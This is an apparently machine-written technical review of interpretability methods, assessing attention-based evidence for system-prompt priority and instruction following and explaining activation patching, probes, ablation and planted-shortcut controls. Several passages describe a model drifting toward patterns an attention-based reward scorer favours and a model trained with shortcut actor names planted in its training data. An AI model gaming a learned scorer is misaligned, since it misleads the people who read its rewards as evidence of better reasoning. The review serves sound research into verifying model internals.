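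Chen and colleagues trained five models with HIPO but report attention for only one, Qwen3-1.7B. They ran it on 200 prompts before and after training and recorded attention at the last token of each prompt. Both versions therefore read identical text, which is a strength. However, the measurement covers only that token, and a model may attend differently a hundred tokens into its reply.

The choice of heads is harder to defend. In each layer, Chen and colleagues kept the heads that attended furthest back on average. They don't state what share of heads they kept, or whether they kept the same ones in both versions. A head that puts all its weight on the first token gets the highest possible distance score, so the rule favors heads that use that token as an attention sink. They don't mention excluding the first token, so some of the attention they count as going to the system prompt may come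 from idle heads.

| Measure | Before | After | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention mass on the system prompt | 0.8222 | 0.8272 | +0.6% |
| Attention mass on the user prompt | 0.0991 | 0.0951 | −4.0% |
| Attention mass on the farthest 20% of the input | 0.6362 | 0.6418 | +0.9% |
| Attention mass on the nearest 20% of the input | 0.2083 | 0.2034 | −2.4% |
| System-to-user ratio | 9.218 | 9.719 | +5.4% |

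Attention mass is the sum of the attention weights over a span of text. The system prompt's mass rose by 0.005, or half a percentage point, yet the system-to-user ratio rose by 5.4%. The ratio makes the change look larger because its denominator, the user prompt's mass, is small. Dividing the average system mass by the average user mass gives 8.30 before training and 8.70 after, a rise of 4.8%. If only the system prompt's mass had changed, the ratio would have risen by 0.6%, so nearly all of the rise comes from a slight drop in the user prompt's mass.

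The published ratios are higher than 8.30 and 8.70, probably because Chen and colleagues computed a ratio for each prompt and then averaged the ratios. This gives extra weight to prompts where the user's message gets very little attention. Suppose the user's share of attention falls by 0.002. If it started at 0.02 and the system prompt's share is 0.90, the ratio rises from 45 to 50. If it started at 0.10 and the system prompt's share is 0.82, the ratio rises from 8.2 to 8.4.

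Attention mass also grows with the length of the text. System prompts in this dataset can be long, with tool lists or pages of FAQs. If a system prompt had 800 tokens and the user's message had 40, the figures above would mean that each user token got more than twice the attention of each system token. High mass didn't guarantee compliance either. The untrained model already gave the system prompt 82% of the measured attention but scored only 0.56 out of 1 for compliance on conflicting prompts.

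Chen and colleagues call the shift statistically significant but give no error margin or test result. With 200 paired prompts, even a tiny shift can be significant if it is consistent. They also report attention for only one trained checkpoint, so another training run might show a different shift.

The most useful missing figure is attention to the system prompt in a comparison model. Chen and colleagues had a suitable model, another copy of Qwen3-1.7B that they trained only to satisfy the user, which lowered its compliance on conflicting prompts to 0.49. If attention to the system prompt also rose by 0.005 in that copy, the shift would not be evidence that a model gives the system prompt priority.

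The measurements support, at most, the cautious claim in the HIPO paper's section on attention, which says that the shift "helps explain" the improvement and that attention weights are not strict causal proof. Other parts of the paper make stronger claims. The introduction calls the same shift "the underlying mechanistic driver of HIPO's success", the abstract describes the analysis as a principled foundation for reliable deployment, and the conclusion calls it "a rigorous, mechanistic foundation".

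### What happens when attention is pushed directly

If compliance improves because the model attends more to the system prompt, forcing it to attend more to the prompt should also help. Chen and colleagues tested two methods that do this, although they included them as competing methods, not to test this explanation.

Split-Softmax, from *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024), needs no training. Suppose a head gives the system prompt a total share π. The method changes that share to π*ᵏ*, where *k* is between 0 and 1, and shrinks the other weights so that the total is still 1:

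- weights on system prompt tokens are multiplied by π*ᵏ* / π
- all other weights are multiplied by (1 − π*ᵏ*) / (1 − π)

*Don't Forget the Enjoin* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2025) presents FocalLoRA, which finds the heads whose attention changes most when system and user instructions conflict, then fine-tunes only those heads to focus on the system prompt.

The table gives compliance on conflicting prompts, as scored by the language model DeepSeek-V3.2.

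| | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Phi-3 3.8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Split-Softmax | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| FocalLoRA | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| HIPO | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

For Qwen3-1.7B, the margins of error are 0.03 to 0.04, so the first three scores are indistinguishable and HIPO's is clearly higher. DeepSeek-V3.2 also supplied the rewards in HIPO's training, which might favor HIPO. But when Claude scored the same model's replies to conflicting and compatible prompts together, neither attention method improved on the original (0.299 and 0.297, against 0.301).

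Chen and colleagues conclude from the DeepSeek scores that ordinary supervised fine-tuning struggles to "genuinely internalize" the priority of system prompts. But Claude scored the fine-tuned model higher than the HIPO model, 0.527 to 0.489. If fine-tuning works about as well as HIPO, it matters a great deal whether fine-tuning also shifts attention, which Chen and colleagues don't report.

These results weaken the attention account, since two methods designed to raise attention to the system prompt brought no clear gain in compliance. They don't refute it, partly because Chen and colleagues give no attention figures for either method and no value for *k*, so the size of the attention shift in these reruns is unknown. If the average is treated as a single head, *k* = 0.97 would raise a share of 0.822 to 0.827, almost exactly HIPO's shift. Setting *k* = 0.5 would raise it to 0.907, and a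 shift that large could do damage that a small one would not.

Which heads change may also matter. Split-Softmax applies the same rule to every head, while HIPO may have changed a few important ones. *Spotlight Your Instructions* (2025) steers attention toward instructions while the model runs, and its results varied widely with the heads and layers steered. Steering one head in one layer, or all the heads in one layer, mostly did worse than no steering, but the paper's own method did better.

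HIPO also updated all of the model's weights, including those that determine what a head takes from each token, so extra attention might help only in combination with those other changes. The reruns may also understate how well the two methods work. Shi and colleagues report a 35.52% improvement in compliance for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on their own benchmark. Split-Softmax was meant for long conversations, in which attention to the system prompt fades, so it may have little to correct in a single exchange.

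A more direct test would apply the Split-Softmax formula to the HIPO model. Setting *k* to about 1.03 would lower the system prompt's share of attention from 0.827 to 0.822. If compliance stayed at 0.70, the average shift is very unlikely to have caused the improvement. A sharp fall in compliance would be the first real evidence that it did.

### Two studies with behavioral tests

In *Replay Failures as Successes*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained models to follow instructions with several constraints, such as a length limit and a required format. When a reply meets only some of the constraints, their method, hindsight instruction replay (HiR), deletes the unmet ones from the instruction and rewards the reply as a success on the shortened version. Zhang and colleagues report that the trained models attend more to the words that state constraints.

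In the second study, *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven models to act in three simulated environments: household chores (ALFWorld), science experiments (ScienceWorld) and online shopping (WebShop). As training went on, the models' attention generally shifted in the opposite direction from the first study, away from the task description and toward their current observations.

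| Check | Zhang and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they averaged | Attention to each prompt token; heads and layers not stated | Attention per task token, over all heads and layers |
| Same text for both models | Apparently not, since they measured while each model wrote its reply | Yes, 500 fixed prompts with fixed replies per environment |
| Size of the change | Shading in heat maps for two prompts, without numbers | Measured at eight points, from before training to step 800 |
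| Error margins | None for attention | Over test cases for behavior, but not over training runs |
| Comparison model | Same data, rewarded for the share of constraints met | Same data, with an added training objective |
| Attention as a training target | No | No |
| Intervention on attention | No | No |

The attention heat maps are weak evidence because they cover only two selected prompts, which is enough to illustrate a pattern but not to show how common it is. One prompt asks for a critique in capital letters, and the HiR model puts more attention on the words "capital letters" than the comparison model does.

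Zhang and colleagues also measured which weights changed most relative to their original size. The value matrices changed most, and the researchers interpret this as a sign that HiR mainly improves how the model attends. However, value matrices don't set attention weights, so this evidence suggests, if anything, a change that a heat map cannot show.

The behavioral results are much better. On IFEval, a benchmark of checkable instructions, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rose from 71.2% to 83.6% with HiR and to 79.1% with the comparison method. On IFBench, which uses unfamiliar types of constraint, it rose from 23.8% to 30.4% with HiR and to 26.6% with the comparison method. HiR therefore probably improves instruction following, but these scores don't show what role attention played, because a model that improved in some other way could score just as well.

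Liu and colleagues used a behavioral test that fits their attention claim more closely. Later tokens can also carry the content of the task description, so they replaced the task and kept everything else the same. If the original task was to buy a blue item and the recorded next step was to select blue, the new task might ask for a red one. A model that uses the task description should then stop selecting blue.

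Before training, the models rarely repeated the recorded action. After 800 steps, they repeated it more often in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and environment. In ALFWorld, the rate for Ministral-8B rose from 6% to 55%. Some of this rise could come from learning the required format, because replies in the wrong format counted as not repeating the action. But the rate also rose between step 20 and step 800 in the same 20 combinations, so formatting probably doesn't explain all of it.

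In ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, changes in attention matched changes in behavior for all seven models. Most heads attended less to the task, and unsuitable actions became more common. The two matched less consistently in WebShop.

| Model in WebShop | Heads with less attention to the task | Unsuitable action before training | At step 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85.4% | 0.1% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.8% | 6.2% | 7.7% |
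| Qwen3-32B | 70.2% | 6.3% | 14.8% |
| Ministral-8B | 66.8% | 4.9% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.4% | 7.4% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.0% | 10.0% | 8.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 47.9% | 2.3% | 17.9% |

Attention fell in most of Qwen3-4B's heads, but the model's behavior improved slightly. In Llama-3.2-3B, attention fell in fewer than half of the heads, and the unsuitable action became almost eight times as common. Counting heads ignores how far attention fell in each, so this is a rough comparison. Even so, a reader could not have identified the models whose behavior got worse from the attention column alone.

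Liu and colleagues write in their introduction that the fall in attention "directly shows" reduced reliance on task descriptions. In an appendix, they more accurately call the link between attention and behavior descriptive. The evidence for reduced reliance comes from the replacement test, which would support the claim without any attention data. In a related test, which needs no access to a model's internals, they replaced the task description with "xxxx" and allowed the model to ask for clarification. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol still took an action in 81.3% of its ALFWorld replies.

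They also tried to correct the problem with an added training objective. For each recorded reply, it compares how poorly the model predicts that reply under a similar but different task and under the original one:

ρ = prediction loss under the other task / prediction loss under the original task

A high ρ means the reply depends on the task. The objective penalizes the model whenever ρ falls below its value at the start of training. In Qwen3-8B, this led to more attention to the task description and fewer unsuitable actions than ordinary fine-tuning. Average success on unfamiliar types of task or product rose from 42.5% to 47.6% across the three environments and three training runs. The objective may have changed attention and behavior separately, so the experiment doesn't show that one caused the other. But the objective didn't directly target attention, so the rise in attention is at least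 independent of what the training rewarded.

### When training rewards attention itself

Han, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think*, gave up that independence on purpose. They trained a small network, the Attention Process Reward Model, to score the attention weights and final-layer vectors recorded while a language model solves a problem. The scorer learned to rate correct solutions above incorrect ones, and real attention patterns above scrambled copies. Reinforcement learning then used its scores as part of the reward:

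*A*ᵢ = *A*ᵢ(base) + β (*s*ᵢ − average *s* in the group)

Here *A*ᵢ determines how strongly training reinforces solution *i*, *s*ᵢ is the scorer's rating, and the group consists of other attempts at the same problem. The constant β sets the rating's weight.

The ratings rose during training, which Han and colleagues interpret as continued improvement in the reasoning that the scorer values. But training rewarded higher ratings, so a rise would be expected whether the model reasoned better or drifted toward patterns the scorer happens to favor. Pruthi and colleagues showed that a model under pressure to change its attention can do so while still relying on the same words. Han and colleagues regularly retrained the scorer on new solutions, which should make its mistakes harder to exploit. Retraining also changed the scale of the ratings, so they can't be compared across the whole run.

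The scorer may not depend much on attention. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, it ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones 78.55% of the time, and 62.54% when the researchers shuffled the attention data. A version trained without scrambled copies scored 76.43% normally and 76.16% with shuffled data, so it ignored attention almost entirely but was only about two points worse than the original.

Han and colleagues argue that rewards based on text miss real differences in reasoning, because different attention weights can give the same output. But if the outputs are the same, every later layer receives the same input, so the difference in weights cannot affect the answer. A scorer that reads the weights could still reward one pattern over the other.

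The method raised the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts by an average of 2.88 percentage points across five comparisons. This is good evidence that the added reward is useful, but it doesn't show that better attention patterns caused the improvement. The same caution applies to FocalLoRA, which trains selected heads to focus on the system prompt. After training of this kind, evidence that the model relies on the intended text has to come from something the training did not target, such as how the model behaves when that text changes.

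### An attention change followed by an intervention

*Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (2026) took the step that the studies of HIPO, HiR and language agents left out. Its researchers trained a LoRA, a small set of added weights, and kept the original weights frozen. The test problems require a model to follow a chain of links from one line of text to another. In the Ouro model, some attention heads that had mostly attended no more than one link back began to attend further back. On the paper's measure of attention to more distant lines, three of these heads rose from at most 0.02 to between 0.78 and 1.06.

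The researchers then removed heads from another model, Qwen3-8B with the LoRA, and measured its accuracy on problems of three lengths.

| Heads removed | 8 lines | 12 lines | 16 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 87% | 89% |
| Eight that look further back | 79% | 68% | 65% |
| Eight random heads | 95% | 87% | 90% |
| Ten that look one link back | 55% | 46% | 53% |
| Ten random heads in the same layers | 94% | 79% | 83% |

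The rows for random heads are essential because removing any ten heads from those layers lowered the score by up to eight points. Compared with random heads, removing the eight that attend further back lowered it by 16 to 25 points, so they do contribute to the trained behavior. The heads that attend only one link back mattered even more, although a search for new long-range attention would have missed them. Removing a head also removes everything else it does, so these results show that the heads matter but don't isolate the effect of where they attend.

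## How to test a model's components by intervening on them

If compliance falls when researchers remove an attention head, they know that the head matters, but not which of its functions matters. Activation patching can be more specific. Researchers run the model on two nearly identical inputs and copy an internal value from one run into the other, so only the information that differs between the inputs changes. The choice of inputs therefore determines what the experiment can find, and the most obvious pair is the wrong one for testing a claim of internalization.

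### A patching experiment from start to finish

1. Write pairs of prompts that differ only in the reason under test.
2. Choose a number that measures the behavior.
3. Run the model on both prompts, then run it again on one of them with an activation copied from the other.
4. Repeat this with control patches that should have no effect, or only a general one.
5. Test the chosen component on prompts that played no part in choosing it.

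Suppose a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that copying activations from "The Louvre is in" into that run finds the parts of the model that deal with the landmark. Copying them from the same sentence in Italian finds the parts that deal with the language. Parts that do the same thing for both prompts in a comparison don't show up.

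For system-prompt priority, a good pair of prompts moves the developer's instruction from the system message to a user message and keeps its place in the order, as Laddha and colleagues did in their behavioral tests. This is better than comparing prompts with and without the instruction, because patching between those would find the parts that carry the instruction's content to the answer, and a model that follows whatever comes first uses those parts as much as one that follows the system role. A second set of pairs can change the position and keep the role. If a head matters for the second set but not the first, that is evidence of a position shortcut. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) separates two properties in the same way for multiple-choice questions, by swapping either the letter of the correct answer or its content.

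The usual output measure is the logit difference. A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities. Here, the measure could be the logit of the first word of a compliant reply minus that of a noncompliant one. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer it to probability because components add to the residual stream, so their effects on logits roughly add up. An increase of 2 in a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting value. Logit differences can also mislead, because a patch that damages the model in general may lower the wrong answer's logit and look like an improvement. Checking the two logits separately guards against this.

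Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, put patching effects on a common scale:

normalized effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

"Clean" is the logit difference on the prompt that produces the behavior, "corrupted" is the difference on the altered prompt, and "patched" is the difference on the altered prompt with one activation restored. If the three values are 4, −1 and 2.5, the effect is (2.5 − (−1)) / (4 − (−1)) = 0.70, so the patch restores 70% of the gap. The scores of different components need not add up to 1, so the rest of the model doesn't necessarily account for the other 30%. For example, two redundant components could each score 1, and two that only work together could each score 0. Pairs with almost no gap between clean and corrupted are best left out, since dividing by a tiny number can produce any score.

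*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) illustrates the last two steps. The researchers chose layers and token positions using 128 questions from one dataset, then tested those same choices on 512 questions from another. They patched in both directions. As controls, they replaced an activation with itself, which should change nothing, and added random vectors of the same length as the real change.

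### What each intervention can show

Putting a clean activation into an altered run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behavior, while putting an altered activation into a clean run tests whether the clean one is necessary for it. Heimersheim and Nanda use a behavior that depends on two components, A and B, to show why the two tests can disagree.

| | The behavior needs both A and B | Either A or B is enough |
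|---|---|---|
| Restore A in the altered run | No effect, because B is still wrong | The behavior returns |
| Alter A in the clean run | The behavior breaks | No effect, because B still works |

An experiment in only one direction would miss both components in one of these columns. Restoring can also overstate the role of later components. Suppose one head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone brings the answer back, because the neuron's clean value already reflects the head's contribution.

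The other methods vary what researchers change and how far the change can spread.

| Method | The change | What a clear effect shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Set a component's output to zero or to its average | The behavior needs the component, given how the rest of the model responds | Which of its functions matters |
| Activation patching | Copy an activation from a paired run | The activation is sufficient or necessary for the difference within the pair | Whether the component computed the information or passed it on |
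| Path patching | Copy an activation, but let only one later component receive it | The effect runs through that connection | What information the connection carries |
| Attention knockout | Stop chosen positions from attending to chosen tokens | The behavior needs that route | Which property of those tokens matters |
| Steering | Add a vector to the residual stream | The vector is sufficient to change the behavior | Whether the model normally uses that direction |
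| Interchange intervention | Swap the part that is supposed to hold a variable | The model responds as a proposed algorithm predicts | Whether another algorithm predicts the same |

Path patching can distinguish two arrangements that look alike in ordinary patching. Head A may affect the answer only through head B, or it may affect the answer directly while B adjusts the strength of the signal. A patch on the direct path from A to the output has an effect only in the second case.

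Attention knockout sets the scores of blocked tokens to minus infinity before they become weights, so those tokens get zero weight and the remaining weights still add up to 1. Blocking only the reply's attention to the system prompt may change little, because the user message's positions may already hold a copy of the instruction. Researchers should therefore also test knockouts that block the user message's attention to the system prompt. Blocking every such route is almost the same as deleting the prompt, so it shows only that the prompt matters.

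*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) uses a related method that freezes attention. Researchers patch an activation but keep all later attention weights as they were in the unpatched run. If the effect disappears, the patch worked by changing where heads attend. This comes much closer to testing an attention explanation than a heat map does. Researchers can also copy activations between checkpoints instead of between prompts to find what training changed.

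Interchange interventions belong to causal abstraction, a framework for testing whether a network implements a given algorithm. For system-prompt priority, the algorithm might have a variable that records which instruction came from the system role and a rule to follow that instruction. Researchers pick the activations that might hold the variable, swap them between two runs, and check whether the output changes as it would if the variable had changed. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of run pairs in which the output changes as predicted. A concept rarely occupies a whole component, so distributed alignment search (DAS) trains one or more directions to swap instead.

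### Why reading information out is not enough

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of the activation vector's entries. If it succeeds, the information is present, but the model may never use it. A probe for roles should succeed almost automatically, because special tokens mark each message's role, and the model processes those tokens even if roles don't affect its behavior.

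Tanyel and Ayvaz cite a pretrained model in which a linear probe could read the moral framing of a case. The direction the probe found was nearly perpendicular to the one that determined the model's moral judgments, and it had no measurable effect on them. A probe can also miss a change that lowers the model's accuracy. In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* (2026), Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues had Llama-3.1-70B complete patterns such as AAABAAA, where the next element is B. When they removed 130 heads that attend to repeated elements, the model's accuracy fell by 5.5 percentage points, but a classifier could still identify the pattern from later heads with 100% accuracy.

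A probe may also have learned the task by itself. Control tasks check for this by training the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels, such as a random category for each word. Suppose a probe scores 95% on the real labels. If it also scores 90% on the arbitrary ones, most of its success may come from its own capacity to memorize. If it scores no better than chance on them, the activations probably make the real property easy to read. Neither result shows that the model uses the property. Amnesic probing tests this by removing the decoded information and checking whether the behavior changes.

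### Backup components and unfamiliar values

Much of what researchers know about patching comes from one task in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model. The prompt introduces two people, Mary and John, and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", so the model should continue with "Mary". Certain attention heads in the last layers, called name movers, copy the right name to the output. If researchers disable a name mover, other heads that are normally not involved in the task partly compensate for the loss.

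Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which such backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, a head that adds 2 to the logit difference would appear to add only 0.6. An effect of that size is usually still visible, but researchers looking only for large effects could discard the head. Kadem and Zheng describe the extreme case, in which removing either of two redundant components has little effect but removing both has a large one. Researchers can therefore remove suspected backups together, or restore a component in an altered run instead of removing it from a clean one. Path patching straight to the output also helps, because it measures a head's direct contribution without including changes in later heads.

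The replacement value can cause the opposite error, in which the measured effect comes from damage to the model. Zeros are the riskiest choice, since a component may never output zeros on real text. An average is safer, but it can also be a value the component doesn't normally output. For example, if a head writes +1 for system instructions and −1 for user instructions, its average is 0, which it may never write.

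Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of altering a prompt. One adds random noise to the vectors of key words, and the other swaps in a similar word, such as "Colosseum" for "Eiffel Tower". In GPT-2 XL, noise made the middle layers look two to five times as important for recalling facts as the swap did. In GPT-2 small, noise made a head that helps with the names task appear to hurt performance. The swap also gave clearer results in some arithmetic tasks. Zhang and Nanda don't conclude that results from noise are false, but they recommend swaps because they give the model a normal sentence. Their evidence that noise disrupts the early layers makes swapping the better default.

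### Effects that any component would produce

Changing almost anything inside a model has some effect. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) tested this kind of intervention on 42 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had answered incorrectly. Replacing one late activation in each with the activation from a similar question that the model had answered correctly fixed 57.1% of the answers, while using an activation from a random question fixed 31.0%. Because all 42 answers started out wrong, any change that flipped an answer raised the score. The evidence that the similar question's activation had a specific effect is therefore the 26-point difference, which is less precise than it looks because there were only 42 questions.

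Random controls can also overturn a finding. *Evidence-Type Competition* (2026) fixed its criteria before each stage of a search for the heads behind a behavior. Three random heads already produced an effect of about 0.4 on the paper's scale, and the paper reported that the search had not isolated a small circuit.

Pinier and colleagues give the clearest demonstration, because they removed attention heads from 17 models and compared each removal with removing the same number of random heads. One group, called "novelty" heads, attends to the element that appears only once in a pattern, which seems useful.

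| Heads removed from Llama-3.1-70B | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 71.5% |
| 800 novelty heads | 63.5% |
| 800 random heads (median) | Below 50% |
| 800 heads with the largest patching effects | 0% |

Removing novelty heads did less damage than removing heads at random, and the same was true on average across the 17 models. Without the random comparison, the eight-point fall from removing novelty heads would look like evidence that they help with the task.

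The control must also match the size of the change. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) tests whether certain layers carry the effect of a system prompt. It replaces activations in the five layers that the prompt changed most with activations from a run without the prompt, and does the same for the five layers that the prompt changed least. A model passes if the first replacement changes its output more, by a margin of 0.01 on a measure of how much of the output looks like code. But the activations in the least-changed layers are nearly the same in both runs, so replacing them should have little effect whatever those layers do. Most models could therefore be expected to pass, so passing is weak evidence about the particular layers tested. Random changes of equal size would make a better control.

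### Learned directions and dormant pathways

The search for a single direction that carries a concept brings another problem. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that patching a direction can produce the expected behavior through a route the model doesn't normally use. A patch along a direction **v** of length 1 changes the activation **h** to

**h** + [(**h**′ − **h**) · **v**] **v**

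where **h**′ is the activation from the other run.

Their smallest example is a network that turns a number *x* into three values, (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs twice the second plus the third, which equals *x*. The first value is disconnected, meaning it never affects the output. The second is dormant, meaning it would affect the output but is always 0. Patching from a run with *x* = 5 into a run with *x* = 1, along the direction that mixes the first two values equally, changes the values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network behaves as if its input were 5, although the patch did not change the third value, which normally determines the output.

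Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the names task. They trained one direction in the feed-forward part of a middle layer and another in the residual stream, each to change which name the model prefers. Then they removed the disconnected part of each direction and patched again. In the table, 100% means the patch cancels the average preference for the correct name, and higher values mean the patch reverses that preference.

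| What they patched | Fall in preference for the correct name | Replies with the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in it | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in it | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

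The feed-forward direction loses most of its effect, but the residual-stream direction keeps most of its own. Makelov and colleagues accept that the residual-stream direction really carries the information, partly because of further experiments on how the model uses it.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They regard such effects as facts about how networks represent information and argue that the test would also reject good explanations. In the small network, for example, the third value clearly carries the input, but when they remove the disconnected part of that direction and patch again, the output rises from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5.

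This counterexample cannot show whether the test works. Removing part of the direction shortens it, and Wu and colleagues leave it short. Restoring its length to 1, as Makelov and colleagues do, would change the values to (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output to 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5. The good direction would then pass, although Wu and colleagues write that restoring the length would widen the gap. The misleading direction passes too, because only one direction in this network affects the output.

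Their objection to the GPT-2 result is stronger. The feed-forward direction changed only 4.2% of the model's outputs, which they read as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues answer that several components share this signal, so one component can matter without changing an output by itself. The two sides may not disagree much, since Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, also co-authored the version that Makelov and colleagues published at a conference in 2024.

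Tanyel and Ayvaz offer a check that doesn't depend on how "illusion" is defined. They compare the effect of patching a learned direction with the effect of patching the whole activation at the same place, which requires no training. When an activation is split into parts at right angles to each other, the effects of the parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole. The learned direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole activation only if the rest of the activation pushes the output the other way. For example, if the direction contributes 8 and the rest contributes −3, the whole contributes 5.

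DAS often finds such parts because its usual training objective keeps rewarding larger effects. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, intervening on one learned direction, located just before the output, shifted the model's verdict on a film review about three times as far as replacing the entire review did. Tanyel and Ayvaz removed most of the excess by changing only the objective, so that it targeted the effect the network itself produces.

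They recommend reporting the effect of the learned direction, the effect of the whole activation, and their ratio, and freezing attention to see how the direction's effect arises. If the learned direction has an effect but the whole activation doesn't, the result is not evidence that the model uses that location. The GPT-2 feed-forward direction fails this check. But the accepted residual-stream direction also has a larger effect than the whole activation (140.7% against 123.6%), so a ratio above 1 doesn't prove that a direction is wrong, though the extra effect shouldn't count in its favor.

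### When several explanations fit the same data

An explanation can pass every test so far even when other explanations are equally good. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Méloux and colleagues (2025) showing that many algorithms can match the same network. The small network above is an example, since Wu and colleagues point out that it can be read as copying its input in two different ways.

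When several explanations fit the results, the ambiguity matters for an internalization claim if they predict different behavior in new situations. For example, one explanation might be a circuit that responds to an instruction's role, and another a circuit that responds to its position. If both circuits respond to the role, choosing between them may not matter. Researchers can resolve the ambiguity by listing the explanations that fit and designing an intervention for which they predict different results.

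Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak conditions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if researchers may use arbitrarily complicated mappings between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. The main conditions are that different inputs always give different activations and that every possible output can be produced by some activation. Each activation then still contains all the information in the input, so a powerful enough mapping can compute the algorithm's variables itself and write back an activation that forces the required output. Researchers would then credit the network with computation that the mapping performed.

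Their experiments support the proof. With nonlinear mappings, untrained language models with random weights reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on the names task. Wu and colleagues treat 100% accuracy as a sign that an algorithm faithfully explains a network under the interventions performed. Sutter and colleagues show that this inference fails unless the mapping is restricted.

Most studies allow only linear mappings, so the general proof does not apply to them. Researchers disagree about whether this restriction is justified. It is reasonable if models encode concepts as directions, but Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that some concepts are not encoded that way, and a linear method could miss them. They see no principled way to choose how complicated a mapping may be. However, they found that simpler mappings became enough for a perfect match as training progressed,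 which suggests a practical guide. Researchers can fix the type of mapping in advance and run the same search on a copy of the model with random weights. A match that appears only in the trained model is better evidence than a high score alone.

### Trying the method on a planted shortcut

None of these checks shows whether a method would find a shortcut if there were one. Researchers can test this with a positive control, in which they give a model a known shortcut. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) trained GPT-2 to classify short excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative. They inserted one actor's name only into positive reviews and another's only into negative ones. The planted names appeared in 0.3% of the 24,862 training reviews.

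They first confirmed that the model had learned the shortcut. Accuracy on positive reviews was 84.1% with the original names and 54.3% with the "bad" actor. On negative reviews, it was 69.9% with the original names and 33.4% with the "good" actor. The average drop was 33 points, compared with 11 points when the names appeared in 0.1% of the training reviews and 72 points when they appeared in 1%. A series like this can show how strong a shortcut must be before a method detects it.

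To find the components responsible, Eshuijs and colleagues replaced the bad actor's name with a random name of the same gender and number of tokens. Path patching pointed mainly to one attention head in the last layer, with smaller effects from two heads in the layer before. The last-layer head also attended more to the bad actor's name than to random names. Patching the inputs to these heads showed that they relied mostly on the feed-forward parts of earlier layers, especially the first. The feed-forward parts apparently retrieve something the model has learned about the name, and the late heads use it to shift the prediction toward one label.

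Eshuijs and colleagues then tested whether this circuit is sufficient by running reviews with a random name and copying in the circuit's activations from the run with the bad actor.

| Reviews | Accuracy with random name | With bad actor | With random name and copied circuit | Share of effect reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 83.1% | 63.5% | 72.1% | 57% |
| Negative | 72.2% | 88.8% | 83.6% | 69% |

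The circuit explains more than half of the shortcut, but between 31% and 43% of the effect must come from somewhere else. Misleading names lowered accuracy by an average of 30 points with the late heads active and 6 points with them disabled. Disabling the heads barely changed accuracy with the original names. Nearly all of the remaining loss was in negative reviews with the good actor, where accuracy was still 11 points lower. Eshuijs and colleagues had traced the circuit using the bad actor, so part of the good actor's effect may depend on other components.

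This validates the method for one small model and one simple cue, a name in the text. A position shortcut in a chat model could be spread over many more components. In a test of system-prompt priority, a suitable positive control would be a copy of the model trained to favor whichever instruction comes first.

### Stating what an intervention has shown

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that many disputes about such results arise because researchers don't state in their claims what they measured. They sort questions into three levels, with refusal as their example. A probe can show that refusal correlates with certain activations. An intervention can show that changing those activations changes how often the model refuses on the tested prompts. The third level concerns single cases, such as whether a particular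 harmful reply would have been a refusal if the activations had been different. Answering such a question requires assumptions about everything that stays fixed.

By this standard, a successful patch doesn't reveal *the* mechanism of refusal or show that the effect extends to new attacks. Joshi and colleagues are also stricter than Heimersheim and Nanda about necessity. They treat it as a question of the third kind, because whether a behavior needs a component depends on what the other components would have done. They still recommend patching in both directions as a practical step. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported.

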